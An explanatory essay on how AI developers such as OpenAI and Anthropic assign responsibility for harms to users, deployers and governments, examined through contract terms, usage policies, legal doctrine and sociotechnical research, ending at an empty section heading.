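# How AI developers divide responsibility for harm with users, deployers and governments

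## Who can be responsible for harm from AI, and in what sense

Several parties contribute to most harms that involve an artificial intelligence (AI) model. One company trains the model and sells access to it, other businesses build it into their products, people give it instructions, and governments decide what all of them may do. The companies that train models use their contracts, the documents they publish with each new model, and their statements to courts and lawmakers to set out how they think responsibility should be divided among these parties. They usually treat some harms as faults in the model that they must fix, and assign responsibility for the rest to the other parties.

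Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, and found that 60 appealed to responsibility, accountability or liability. Few defined these terms. Some named developers as the responsible party, while others named designers, institutions or the whole industry.

### One model, three harms

A company might train a language model, a system that produces text in reply to written instructions, then offer it to the public as a chat service and sell access to businesses. A man asks the model about the dose of a drug he takes, follows the answer and ends up in hospital. An employer screens job applications with a tool that runs on the same model, and rejects a qualified woman because her score is low. A call centre uses the model to answer calls and dismisses an agent who had worked there for nine years.

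The company would usually hold the user responsible for the first of these harms. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), ChatGPT users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk" and that the output is no substitute for professional advice. The company would hold the employer responsible for the rejected application. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers may not automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review high-risk recommendations and "remains responsible" for what the business then decides.

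Responsibility for a lost job would fall to government. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered a set of economic ideas for others to "choose among through the democratic process". They included a public wealth fund and fast-response safety net programs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

Of the three people harmed, only the man in hospital agreed to any terms. The applicant and the call-centre agent have no contract with the company that trained the model, and a contract binds only its parties, with very limited exceptions. The company's terms with its customers therefore cannot determine what anyone owes the applicant or the agent.

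### The parties

A developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is the business or public body that builds the model into a service or a decision, and a user is the person who gives the model its instructions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who feels the system's effects but had no part in producing them. When a recruiter runs an AI tool to screen job applicants, the recruiter is a user and the applicants are recipients. The same tool can have several deployers, such as the software firm that builds the model into it and the employer that builds it into its hiring.

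Other documents use different names for the same roles. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Anthropic calls its business customers "operators".

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot owe duties or deserve blame. No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, and in their view AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Philosophers dispute the reasons, but most accept the conclusion for present systems. A company therefore cannot discharge a duty by saying that the model made the decision, so any inquiry into fault has to extend to the people and institutions behind the model.

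### Four senses of responsibility

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish the meanings of "responsible", which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Hart also counted the mental capacity to answer for one's actions as a separate sense. Porter and colleagues take that capacity for granted in people and institutions, so they use four senses: causing a harm, having the job of preventing it, being morally to blame for it, and being legally liable for it. In the three cases here, legal liability mostly means owing compensation.

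Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A condition passes if it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to bring about the harm, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. For the man in hospital, the set might include the wrong answer about the dose, his trust in it, his kidney trouble and the lack of a pharmacist at that hour. Each of these passes, so the developer and the patient are both causes of the injury, and the test does not rank them.

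Before anything goes wrong, a party can be responsible for preventing a harm because its role carries that task or duty. After a harm, a party is morally to blame only if it caused the harm, could in practice have avoided causing it, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of some standard of care for others. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* separates the first three conditions, which make the harm someone's doing, from the fourth, which makes resentment or punishment fitting. According to *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020), the argument over developers' responsibility is mostly about causation and knowledge, since nobody can fully predict what a system that learns from data will do.

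A party can be responsible in one of these senses without the others. The developer is a cause of the call-centre agent's dismissal, because without the model the agent would have kept the job, at least for a while. But if the employer gave proper notice and pay, nobody has broken a legal duty and perhaps nobody is to blame. The government may be responsible for supporting the agent through unemployment insurance, even though it did nothing to cause the dismissal.

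A developer can also be to blame without owing compensation. Suppose it knew from its own tests that the model often got doses wrong, and released it without disclosing this. It would deserve blame even if an immunity, a legal rule that bars a claim regardless of fault, blocked the patient's lawsuit.

Conversely, if a recruiter unlawfully discriminates against the applicant, the employer may have to pay however carefully it supervised its staff. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of AI in safety-critical systems, treats it as responsibility without causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the recruiter must have caused the harm and the law then attributes the recruiter's wrong to the employer.

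### Three ways the law can respond

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a claimant has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. The defendant can contest each point. The man in hospital would have to show that a developer owes care to a stranger who types in a question about drugs, that a reasonable developer would have done more (such as testing the model on dosing questions), that the extra care would have prevented his injury, and that the injury is the kind of harm the duty exists to prevent.

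Under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. One reason for this rule is that a maker can spread the cost of injuries over everyone who buys the product. The patient would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The dispute would therefore be about what counts as a defect, especially a design defect, which is a danger in the design that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Product liability mostly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it fits the applicant's case poorly and would not help the call-centre agent at all.

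Both kinds of liability apply only after somebody gets hurt. Under regulation before sale, a maker must meet certain requirements before the product reaches anyone, as drug companies do. The EU's AI Act requires producers of high-risk systems to assess whether their systems comply with the Act before deployment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles, including what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. These checks work best when the regulator knows what the product is for. A self-driving car has one use, whereas the model in the three cases answers medical questions, scores applicants and talks to customers.

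### The developers' division at its strongest

Under the strongest version of this division, the developer is responsible for the model's properties, such as its accuracy, biases and resistance to abuse. Users and deployers are responsible for what they ask of the model and what they do with the output. Governments are responsible for who gains and who loses when the technology spreads through an economy.

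No developer states this view quite so cleanly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says that the company is "ultimately responsible for Claude" and, in the same passage, that operators "take on responsibility" for appropriate use on their own platforms. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), goes further than the pure version of the view requires by accepting a duty to minimise harm that extends to "potential corrosive societal effects".

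One reason for dividing responsibility is that developers and users know different things. Developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how each customer will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know about the failures. It seems sensible for each to answer for what they know, but this argument depends on them sharing information with each other. For example, a patient who has never seen an error rate for dosing questions is poorly placed to bear the risk of an error.

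Another reason to hold users responsible for some of their conduct is their freedom. Askell and colleagues want the model to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them. They discuss a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. The model cannot check her claim, and they conclude that it should answer with care unless the context makes the claim implausible or calls for caution. A developer that was liable for every false claim of this kind would have a strong incentive to refuse real nurses too. This seems to be the best argument for leaving some responsibility with users, and it is weakest where the user is vulnerable or somebody else bears the harm.

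The argument for leaving distribution to governments is that they have democratic legitimacy. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI companies alone. A developer that chose which occupations to spare, or how much each displaced worker should receive, would be making economic policy without a vote. This is a valid objection to letting developers decide, but a much weaker one to making them pay under rules that a legislature has written.

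All three reasons also suit the companies that give them. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, read an earlier wording of OpenAI's rules on legal and medical advice as an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. The reasons may still be right, but they need to be tested against something other than the developers' own claims.

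### Four questions to ask of any division

Deciding who is responsible for harm from AI involves asking who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it and how burdensome that would be, who had the relevant information, and whether the party given the duty can carry it out. These questions follow from the conditions for blame and negligence above, and they resemble Reed and colleagues' proposal to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

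Foresight here means being able to expect a kind of harm, rather than a particular accident. The developer could not have known about this patient, but it could expect some users to act on medical answers, and its warning against doing so is good evidence that it did. Harm is harder to foresee with AI agents, which receive a goal from the user and work out how to achieve it themselves. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

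Some ways of preventing harm are much more burdensome than others. The patient could have rung a pharmacist, which takes ten minutes. The developer could train the model to refuse all questions about doses, which would protect him but deny answers to every nurse and carer who asks the same thing. More testing would cost the developer money but take nothing from users. A fair comparison has to consider the least burdensome effective measure open to each party, and a developer that mentions only blanket refusal has left out its better options.

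Even if the employer foresees the risk of bias in screening tools, it may lack the information to tell whether this one is biased, because another company holds the test results. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks does not reach companies further down the chain: companies keep it confidential, the company that created a risk sometimes does not know it has done so, and some risks arise only when several companies' components interact, so nobody can see them until the system is in use. They conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

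Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails that standard. They say the nearest human can then become a "liability sink" if they bear the legal costs, and a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame. Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

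The recruiter in the hiring case could end up in a similar position. Formally, her review makes the arrangement acceptable. But if she has to approve four hundred scores before lunch without an explanation of how the tool produced them, and her manager counts how many she clears, her review will protect the developer and the employer far more than the applicant.

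## What developers accept and what they pass on

Developers' contracts are more precise about responsibility than their public statements. Anyone who opens a chat account accepts one set of terms, a business that buys access to the model accepts another, and both accept the usage policy. In their current documents, OpenAI and Anthropic leave nearly all the financial risk with users and businesses. The companies remain responsible for making the model itself safe, but they describe this responsibility in separate documents, where they promise no compensation.

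### Terms for individual users

OpenAI's terms of use, in force since 1 January 2026, make users responsible for "Content", which includes the model's replies as well as their own instructions. Users must check a reply for accuracy before they use or share it. They may not use a reply about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as a decision about credit, housing or a job. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and does not warrant that it will be accurate.

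OpenAI's terms also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under this cap, the man in hospital could recover at most $100 if he used a free account, or $240 if he had paid $20 a month for a year. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, so they might not hold for a physical injury like his.

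He would also have to take his claim to a private arbitrator or a small claims court, unless he had opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening his account. The terms rule out jury trials and class actions. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50.

Anthropic asks more of individual users than OpenAI does. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that use of the service is "solely at your own risk" and cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. They exclude direct and indirect damages, even foreseeable ones, including in claims for negligence and strict liability. Individuals must also indemnify Anthropic against losses arising from their use of the service, which OpenAI requires only of businesses. If a user published a false accusation that Claude wrote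 about a neighbour, and the neighbour sued Anthropic, the user would have to pay Anthropic's legal fees and any damages under this clause.

Both companies have separate terms for people in much of Europe, where the law restricts such clauses more tightly. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, for example, are a contract with its Irish subsidiary.

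### Forbidden uses and human review

The usage policies mostly concern what people do with the model. OpenAI's current policies, in effect since 20 November 2026, forbid crimes such as fraud, malicious hacking and the sexual exploitation of children, along with some activities that are often lawful, such as political campaigning and real-money gambling. National security and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access.

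OpenAI lets customers automate "high-stakes actions" only with human review in 12 sensitive areas, including medicine, credit, employment, housing and migration. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this requirement among those the company clarified. The rule now expressly covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions, so it would apply to an AI agent that files a benefit claim. OpenAI does not define what counts as a review or who is competent to do one.

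Anthropic's policy is more specific. In 11 high-risk areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and have the authority to change it. People who receive the advice or are the subject of the decision must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. If machinery could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and its safety limits must work independently of the model.

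On paper, Anthropic's requirement for meaningful review rules out having a recruiter approve four hundred candidate scores in a morning. An employer that allows this is in breach, and it is the employer who has to find the staff and time to meet the standard Anthropic sets.

In the medical case, recommending a dose counts as high-risk, so a hospital that built Claude into an app for patients would need a clinician to check each recommendation. But when the man asks Claude directly through Anthropic's own app, no clinician checks the answer. The policy binds those who submit instructions to the model, so it does not require Anthropic to provide a clinician. Under the consumer terms, he has to check the answer himself.

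### Terms for businesses

Businesses get a more balanced contract, partly because they have lawyers and can negotiate. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will broadly match its documentation. The customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. The agreement caps each party's liability at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid bills and indemnities.

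Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar mutual cap, which expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic also warns customers not to rely on factual statements from the model without checking them, and requires them to give their own users the same warning, so a hospital must warn its patients.

The indemnities determine who pays when an outsider sues. Suppose the rejected job applicant sues both the software firm that built the screening tool and the developer whose model it runs on. Under OpenAI's agreement, the software firm must cover third-party claims related to its application, so it could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages even if it had followed every rule. Under Anthropic's narrower indemnity, the customer pays if the claim relates to data that it or its users supplied, or to a use that broke the usage policy. The software firm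 would have to pay if its clients had skipped the human review, but might not if they had reviewed every score properly. Even then, Anthropic could argue that the applicant's CV was data from the customer. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own violation of the law.

Both developers also promise to defend paying business customers and cover the damages if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property. Anthropic extends this to claims about the data it used for training. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the protection does not apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, modified the output, or switched off OpenAI's filters and safety features.

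This promise weakens a common defence of the developers' position, that they cannot answer for output when they do not control how people use it. They already do so for copyright, provided the customer behaves sensibly and leaves the safeguards on, and they could offer the same terms for other harms. They might not want to, because infringement often originates in the training data, which the developer chose, while an injury from a wrong dose depends partly on how well the patient's kidneys work. But the developer also chose how much to test the model on dosing questions, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

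### Google, Microsoft and the open-weight developers

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Two annotators used a list of 59 questions to examine each service's terms from the position of a consumer in the EU, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. The study used the November 2025 versions of 21 documents, and at least three of the companies have since changed some of their documents.

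The six services assigned responsibility in nearly the same way. All made the user liable for both inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs, explained how a user could control what the model produces, or gave any assurance of accuracy. Google's terms were the only ones without an explicit "as is" clause, but this made little practical difference because they contained no assurance of quality either.

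Only DeepSeek let users train other models on its output, and only DeepSeek applied Chinese law regardless of where the customer lived. Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. Pandit and colleagues point out that the AI Act places the duty to report on companies, and that Mistral's clause did not distinguish companies from individual consumers. The clause could discourage users from reporting the kind of failure that regulators need to know about.

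*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms from the same month, including those of Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that they varied substantially in strictness. Together with the near-uniform results on liability, this suggests that developers disagree more about what to forbid than about who should bear the loss.

Mistral and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers under a licence instead of terms of service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that Meta's licences for its Llama models require people who use or distribute the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. Meta cannot see what they do with their copies or switch them off, so it has to take nearly all its precautions against harm before release.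 The licence shifts the cost of harms Meta failed to prevent to the people who downloaded the model.

### What developers accept

Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern people's behaviour, from model behaviour policies, which govern the model's. Claude's constitution is a model behaviour policy, and so is the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in October 2026. In these documents, each developer treats the model's conduct as its responsibility, including how honest the model should be, what it should refuse and whose instructions it should follow.

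Anthropic takes ultimate responsibility for Claude, but its constitution makes operators responsible for appropriate use on their own platforms. These responsibilities are easy to reconcile when an operator sets Claude a forbidden task, but harder when an operator runs an ordinary health app and Claude gets a dose wrong, because the fault is in Claude's conduct and the use is on the operator's platform. The constitution does not settle who pays in that case. The commercial terms do, largely in Anthropic's favour, because the customer has to judge whether the output is fit to use.

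In their safety frameworks, the leading developers also commit to testing new models for catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and to adding safeguards before releasing a model that poses them. The frameworks cover mass casualties and damage on a similar scale, so the harms to the man in hospital, the applicant and the call-centre agent fall far below their thresholds.

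The usage policies contain smaller commitments. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports and says it builds safeguards suited to younger users. Both companies monitor for abuse and let people appeal when they lose access.

Developers accept the job of preventing some harms but try to avoid legal liability for nearly all of them, with the copyright indemnity as the main exception. The liability cap in OpenAI's consumer terms would apply even after a catastrophe, because it contains no exception for the dangers that the company's own safety framework addresses.

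| Harm | Who bears it under the documents | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| An individual relies on a wrong answer | The user | OpenAI: "sole risk", with a cap at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100. Anthropic: the greater of six months' fees or $100 |
| A business makes a bad high-stakes decision about someone | The business | OpenAI: human review. Anthropic: a qualified person reviews and "remains responsible" |
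| An outsider sues over a customer's application | The customer | OpenAI: indemnity for claims related to the application. Anthropic: indemnity for claims related to the customer's data or to breaches of policy |
| Output infringes copyright | The developer, for paying businesses that keep to the conditions | OpenAI and Anthropic: intellectual property indemnities |
| An AI agent takes a harmful action | The user | OpenAI: users are responsible for agents' actions and purchases. Anthropic: users must ensure that their agents follow the policy |
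| The model behaves badly in general | The developer, as a task | Model Spec and Claude's constitution |
| The model contributes to a catastrophe | The developer, as a task | Safety frameworks |

### Klyman's study of acceptable use policies

In early 2024, Klyman read the usage policies of 30 AI developers, 19 of them based in the United States, line by line. The policies have changed a good deal since then, but this is still the most detailed study of what they contain. Klyman made each distinct prohibition a category, for a total of 127, and counted a policy as including a category only if its wording was nearly identical.

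All 30 policies banned illegal content, but they varied in what else they covered. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and child sexual abuse material in 21. Only eight policies mentioned medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had the most categories, with 69. OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

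These counts reflect how policies are drafted more than how strict they are. A policy with one sentence banning everything illegal might cover as much as another with thirty separate entries, and Klyman accepts that the number of prohibitions does not determine a policy's strength. Open-weight developers, who can do least to enforce their rules, had slightly more prohibitions on average (24.5 against 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that an unenforceable prohibition places little burden on a developer.

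Klyman found very little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers in an earlier survey, ten disclosed some general details and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish such policies largely for public relations, since an unenforced policy places no burden on the company.

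Klyman's most serious charge is that developers use these policies to shift responsibility to people who cannot bear it. The example is self-harm content. It makes sense to hold someone responsible for generating such content to spread it online, but much less sense to do so when someone is thinking of harming themselves and turns to the model for help. Both users break the same rule, but the rule is supposed to protect the second, and the developer is much better placed to make the model respond safely.

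The charge is convincing when applied to users in crisis, but less so when applied to businesses. Klyman expects a policy to influence companies far more than individuals, because companies worry about legal risk. An employer that has read a requirement for human review can hire someone to do it.

### The case for usage policies

Developers still have reasons to keep these policies. They give people notice of what the developer considers dangerous or unacceptable, and most users don't want to generate forbidden content anyway. The policies also give the developer clear grounds for cutting someone off. Without a written rule, a company that suspended a paying customer for running a scam would find it harder to defend itself against a breach of contract claim.

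Usage policies also affect how developers build their models. OpenAI removed some material that conflicted with its usage policies from GPT-4's training data, and trained the model to refuse certain requests. A developer that builds its rules for users into the model in this way is doing some of the work that Klyman accuses it of passing on.

The best argument for usage policies is that developers cannot detect some harmful uses. When a recruiter submits a CV and asks for a score, OpenAI might be able to detect that someone is screening applicants, but it cannot tell from the text whether a person will look at the score before the employer rejects the applicant. Only the employer knows that, so probably only a rule addressed to the employer can work.

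But how much a developer can see is partly its own choice. OpenAI once required businesses to submit their applications for review and wait for approval, according to the change log in its usage policies. It dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later, and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every application would be very burdensome now that so many businesses use the models, and it might well have kept small firms out of the market. But OpenAI could still require registration only for hiring tools or medical apps. In November 2026 it began requiring approval for intermediaries that resell direct access to its models, so it evidently considers prior review workable for some customers.

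The policies also hinder people who are not misusing anything. Klyman's examples include charities that try to reduce the harm from illegal drugs, and a robotics company that might break Meta's rule on heavy machinery by using Llama to turn spoken instructions into commands. None of the seven major developers in a study that Klyman cites had a comprehensive exemption for researchers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for better protection. OpenAI's current policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". The company understandably wants to know who is attacking its systems, but a rule like this makes it harder for outsiders to find the faults that users are supposed to guard against.

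### Whether agreement settles responsibility

Developers could defend the whole arrangement by arguing that the user agreed to the terms and is able to comply with them, so the user should bear the loss. This defense works against everyone who might be harmed only if the agreement also binds people other than the user.

The law usually treats people as having agreed to terms they accepted without reading, if they had reasonable notice. Morally, this consent is fairly weak. Pandit and colleagues cite several studies showing that people do not read online terms, and they found that five of the six services spread theirs across several documents. Individuals cannot negotiate the terms, and competitors offer almost the same ones. Children's consent is weaker still. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and in most American states a minor can usually void a contract.

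The claim of consent is much stronger for business customers. They have advisers and can compare prices and indemnities, and a large customer can ask for changes. A software firm that accepts the risk of claims over its hiring tool has probably made a real decision about that risk.

Users can comply with some duties but not others. A duty to check a dose before taking it is reasonable if the patient understands that he needs to. A duty to ensure that output breaks no law is harder to meet, because a user who asks for a short story has no practical way of knowing whether a paragraph closely copies a published one. Pandit and colleagues stress that the output depends on the model, the developer's hidden instructions and filters, and the user's request, and that the user can change only the request.

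They may overstate the point a little, because users do control whether they publish a story or act on an answer, even though they do not control what the model writes. It is fair to hold users responsible for that step when they can judge the output, but it does not follow that they are responsible for the output's existence. OpenAI's clause on "Content" does not separate these two responsibilities.

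AI agents make compliance harder. OpenAI's service terms require people who use its agents to set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, and take responsibility for the agents' purchases. But agents are useful mainly because they work without constant attention, and users who reviewed every step would lose much of the time they were supposed to save. This gives them a reason to avoid the oversight that the terms require.

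The argument fails altogether for people outside the contract, such as the rejected applicant. The cap, the arbitration clause and the "sole risk" clause do not apply to her. She may still lose, but only under the general law, for instance because the developer owed her no duty.

The indemnity does not change this. If she won $200,000 from the developer, the developer would owe her the full amount and could then try to recover it from the software firm. If the firm had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss. An indemnity moves money between the companies after the victim has established her claim, so it does not show who ought to have prevented the harm.

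State governments are not parties to the contract either, so a user's agreement to arbitrate does not normally prevent a state from enforcing its own consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states and Texas sued in October. The states contrast the company's public promises of safety with harms they attribute to its product. The disclaimers could even help the states, because a company that advertises a product as safe but tells users to rely on it at their own risk has to explain how both statements are true.

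### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

Even people who agreed to the terms may not be bound by all of them. Both companies limit their liability only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI acknowledges that some states and countries do not permit such limits. The $100 cap is therefore the most protection OpenAI can ask a court for, and the court may grant much less.

California law governs OpenAI's main terms of use. A California statute voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Whether a contract can exempt a party from responsibility for ordinary negligence depends on the circumstances. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. The court considered, among other things, whether the service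 was of great public importance, whether the provider had much more bargaining power, and whether the customer could pay extra for protection against negligence.

A chatbot that answers medical questions has some of these features. Its terms are standard, and users cannot pay more for a version whose developer accepts liability for wrong answers. But people can usually do without a chatbot, whereas the patient needed the hospital, and California courts have often enforced releases signed by gym members and skiers. A court might compare the chatbot to the hospital or to the gym, and it is hard to predict which. The decision might depend on how the developer had promoted the service and whether the user had any realistic alternative at the time.

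Courts can also reject a term as unconscionable. In California, this generally requires both an unfair process of agreement and an unfairly one-sided result. OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days, which should help it argue that the process was fair, even if few people opt out.

European consumer law is stricter. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, such as those limiting liability for a consumer's death or injury, or for a service that the supplier performs badly. Under EU product liability law, a maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

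Pandit and colleagues argue that several common clauses could fail the directive's test, including blanket disclaimers of quality and the right to change the service without notice. Their argument is plausible, but no court has endorsed it for these services, and the directive's list only indicates terms that may be unfair. A supplier can defend a change by giving a valid reason, such as security. Pandit and colleagues consider one DeepSeek clause unfair outright, which would have required a European consumer to rely on Chinese law and bring the claim in China.

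Courts interfere much less with contracts between companies. A business that agreed to cap the developer's liability at 12 months' fees is usually bound by the cap, unless the developer was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. An employer that lost a discrimination case because of a fault in the model could therefore owe the applicant full damages and recover no more than that amount from the developer.

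## Can technical and social causes be separated?

Developers divide responsibility for harm on the assumption that its technical and social causes can be separated. A harm is technical if changing the model would remove it, and social if only a change in people's conduct or in institutions would. If so, developers can fix the technical harms and leave the social ones to users, deployers and governments.

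Developers do not apply the claim consistently. A better-trained model would have given the man in hospital the right dose, so his injury counts as technical, even though he could also have prevented it by ringing a pharmacist. OpenAI still tries, through its terms, to leave most of the loss with him.

A deeper problem with separating technical and social causes is that the same model output can be useful or harmful depending on who sends it. Suppose someone asks a model for a polite email telling a customer that the bank has stopped an unusual payment and asking the customer to follow a link to confirm it. The email is a useful warning if the bank sends it, but fraud if an impostor sends it with a link to a copy of the bank's login page. The model's text is the same in both cases, so nobody could identify the fraud from the text alone.

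Taken literally, the test gives this fraud a technical cause, because a model that refused to write any emails would not have helped the impostor. Few people would accept that change. The claim therefore needs to add that the change must remove the harm without removing too many good uses. Deciding how many is too many requires a value judgement.

Developers already make such judgements. Many of them stop their models from producing any nude images, because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model also cannot tell whether an email it writes will be used to cause harm, but refusing to write any emails would be much harder to justify. Developers can therefore treat two harms with the same structure differently, depending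 on what people will give up to prevent them.

### The sociotechnical argument

Researchers call a system sociotechnical when it can't work as intended without both people and machines. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to criticise research on fair machine learning, which mostly treated fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs. It argues that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and workplaces, and not of the tools inside them.

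Their main example is a tool that scores defendants before trial to help a judge decide whom to release. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases a third of the defendants the tool recommends detaining in the other, the court detains 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 20 of every 100 in the second. The developer's guarantee of equal rates holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions.

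Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, because the designer has modelled only part of the system that needs to be fair. They describe four other traps, which concern what designers miss when they ignore the setting. A definition of fairness that suits an employer may not suit a court, because an employer who wrongly passes a weak candidate loses an hour to an interview, whereas a court that wrongly labels a defendant dangerous keeps someone in jail. The same dismissal can be lawful or unlawful depending on the employer's reason, which a formula based on outcomes will not capture. Judges may come to see their role differently once they have scores. A team that starts with a technology may never ask whether anyone should build it.

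The tool's own errors still matter. If it wrongly flagged one group far more often than others, even a perfectly consistent judge would pass that error on. Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the system's boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, and telling people where that boundary lies. They do not ask designers to model all of society.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), extends the argument from fairness to safety. It proposes testing systems at three levels. For misinformation, a capability test would measure how often the model gets facts wrong. A human interaction test would measure whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how the application labels the model's output. A systemic impact test would look for effects on public trust in the media, which depend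 partly on whether a society has good fact-checkers. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between hazards and harms. Bleach in a bottle is a hazard, and it does harm when somebody spills it. Similarly, a false statement from a model might be harmless in a novel but dangerous in an answer about politics.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety tests that existed up to October 2023 and found that most measured capability, while few measured human interaction or systemic impact. They would give developers the main responsibility for testing capability, leave human interaction mostly to the companies that build applications, and have governments and other outside bodies test for systemic impact. This closely resembles the developers' own division, but it assigns the work of testing, not responsibility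 for harm. Weidinger and colleagues also give all parties some responsibility at every level, and say that developers can often still control effects that go beyond a single faulty component.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to misuse. A fraudulent email may contain nothing malicious, because the malicious part is the linked page, which is not in the model's input. Disinformation raises the same problem. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context.

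They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, objects to blanket rules in either direction and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. This seems right, and the case for putting safeguards in the model has grown stronger since 2024 because models now often see more of what their users are doing. An AI agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends the message can see the malicious content, so a developer could reasonably train it to refuse.

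### One premise, two conclusions

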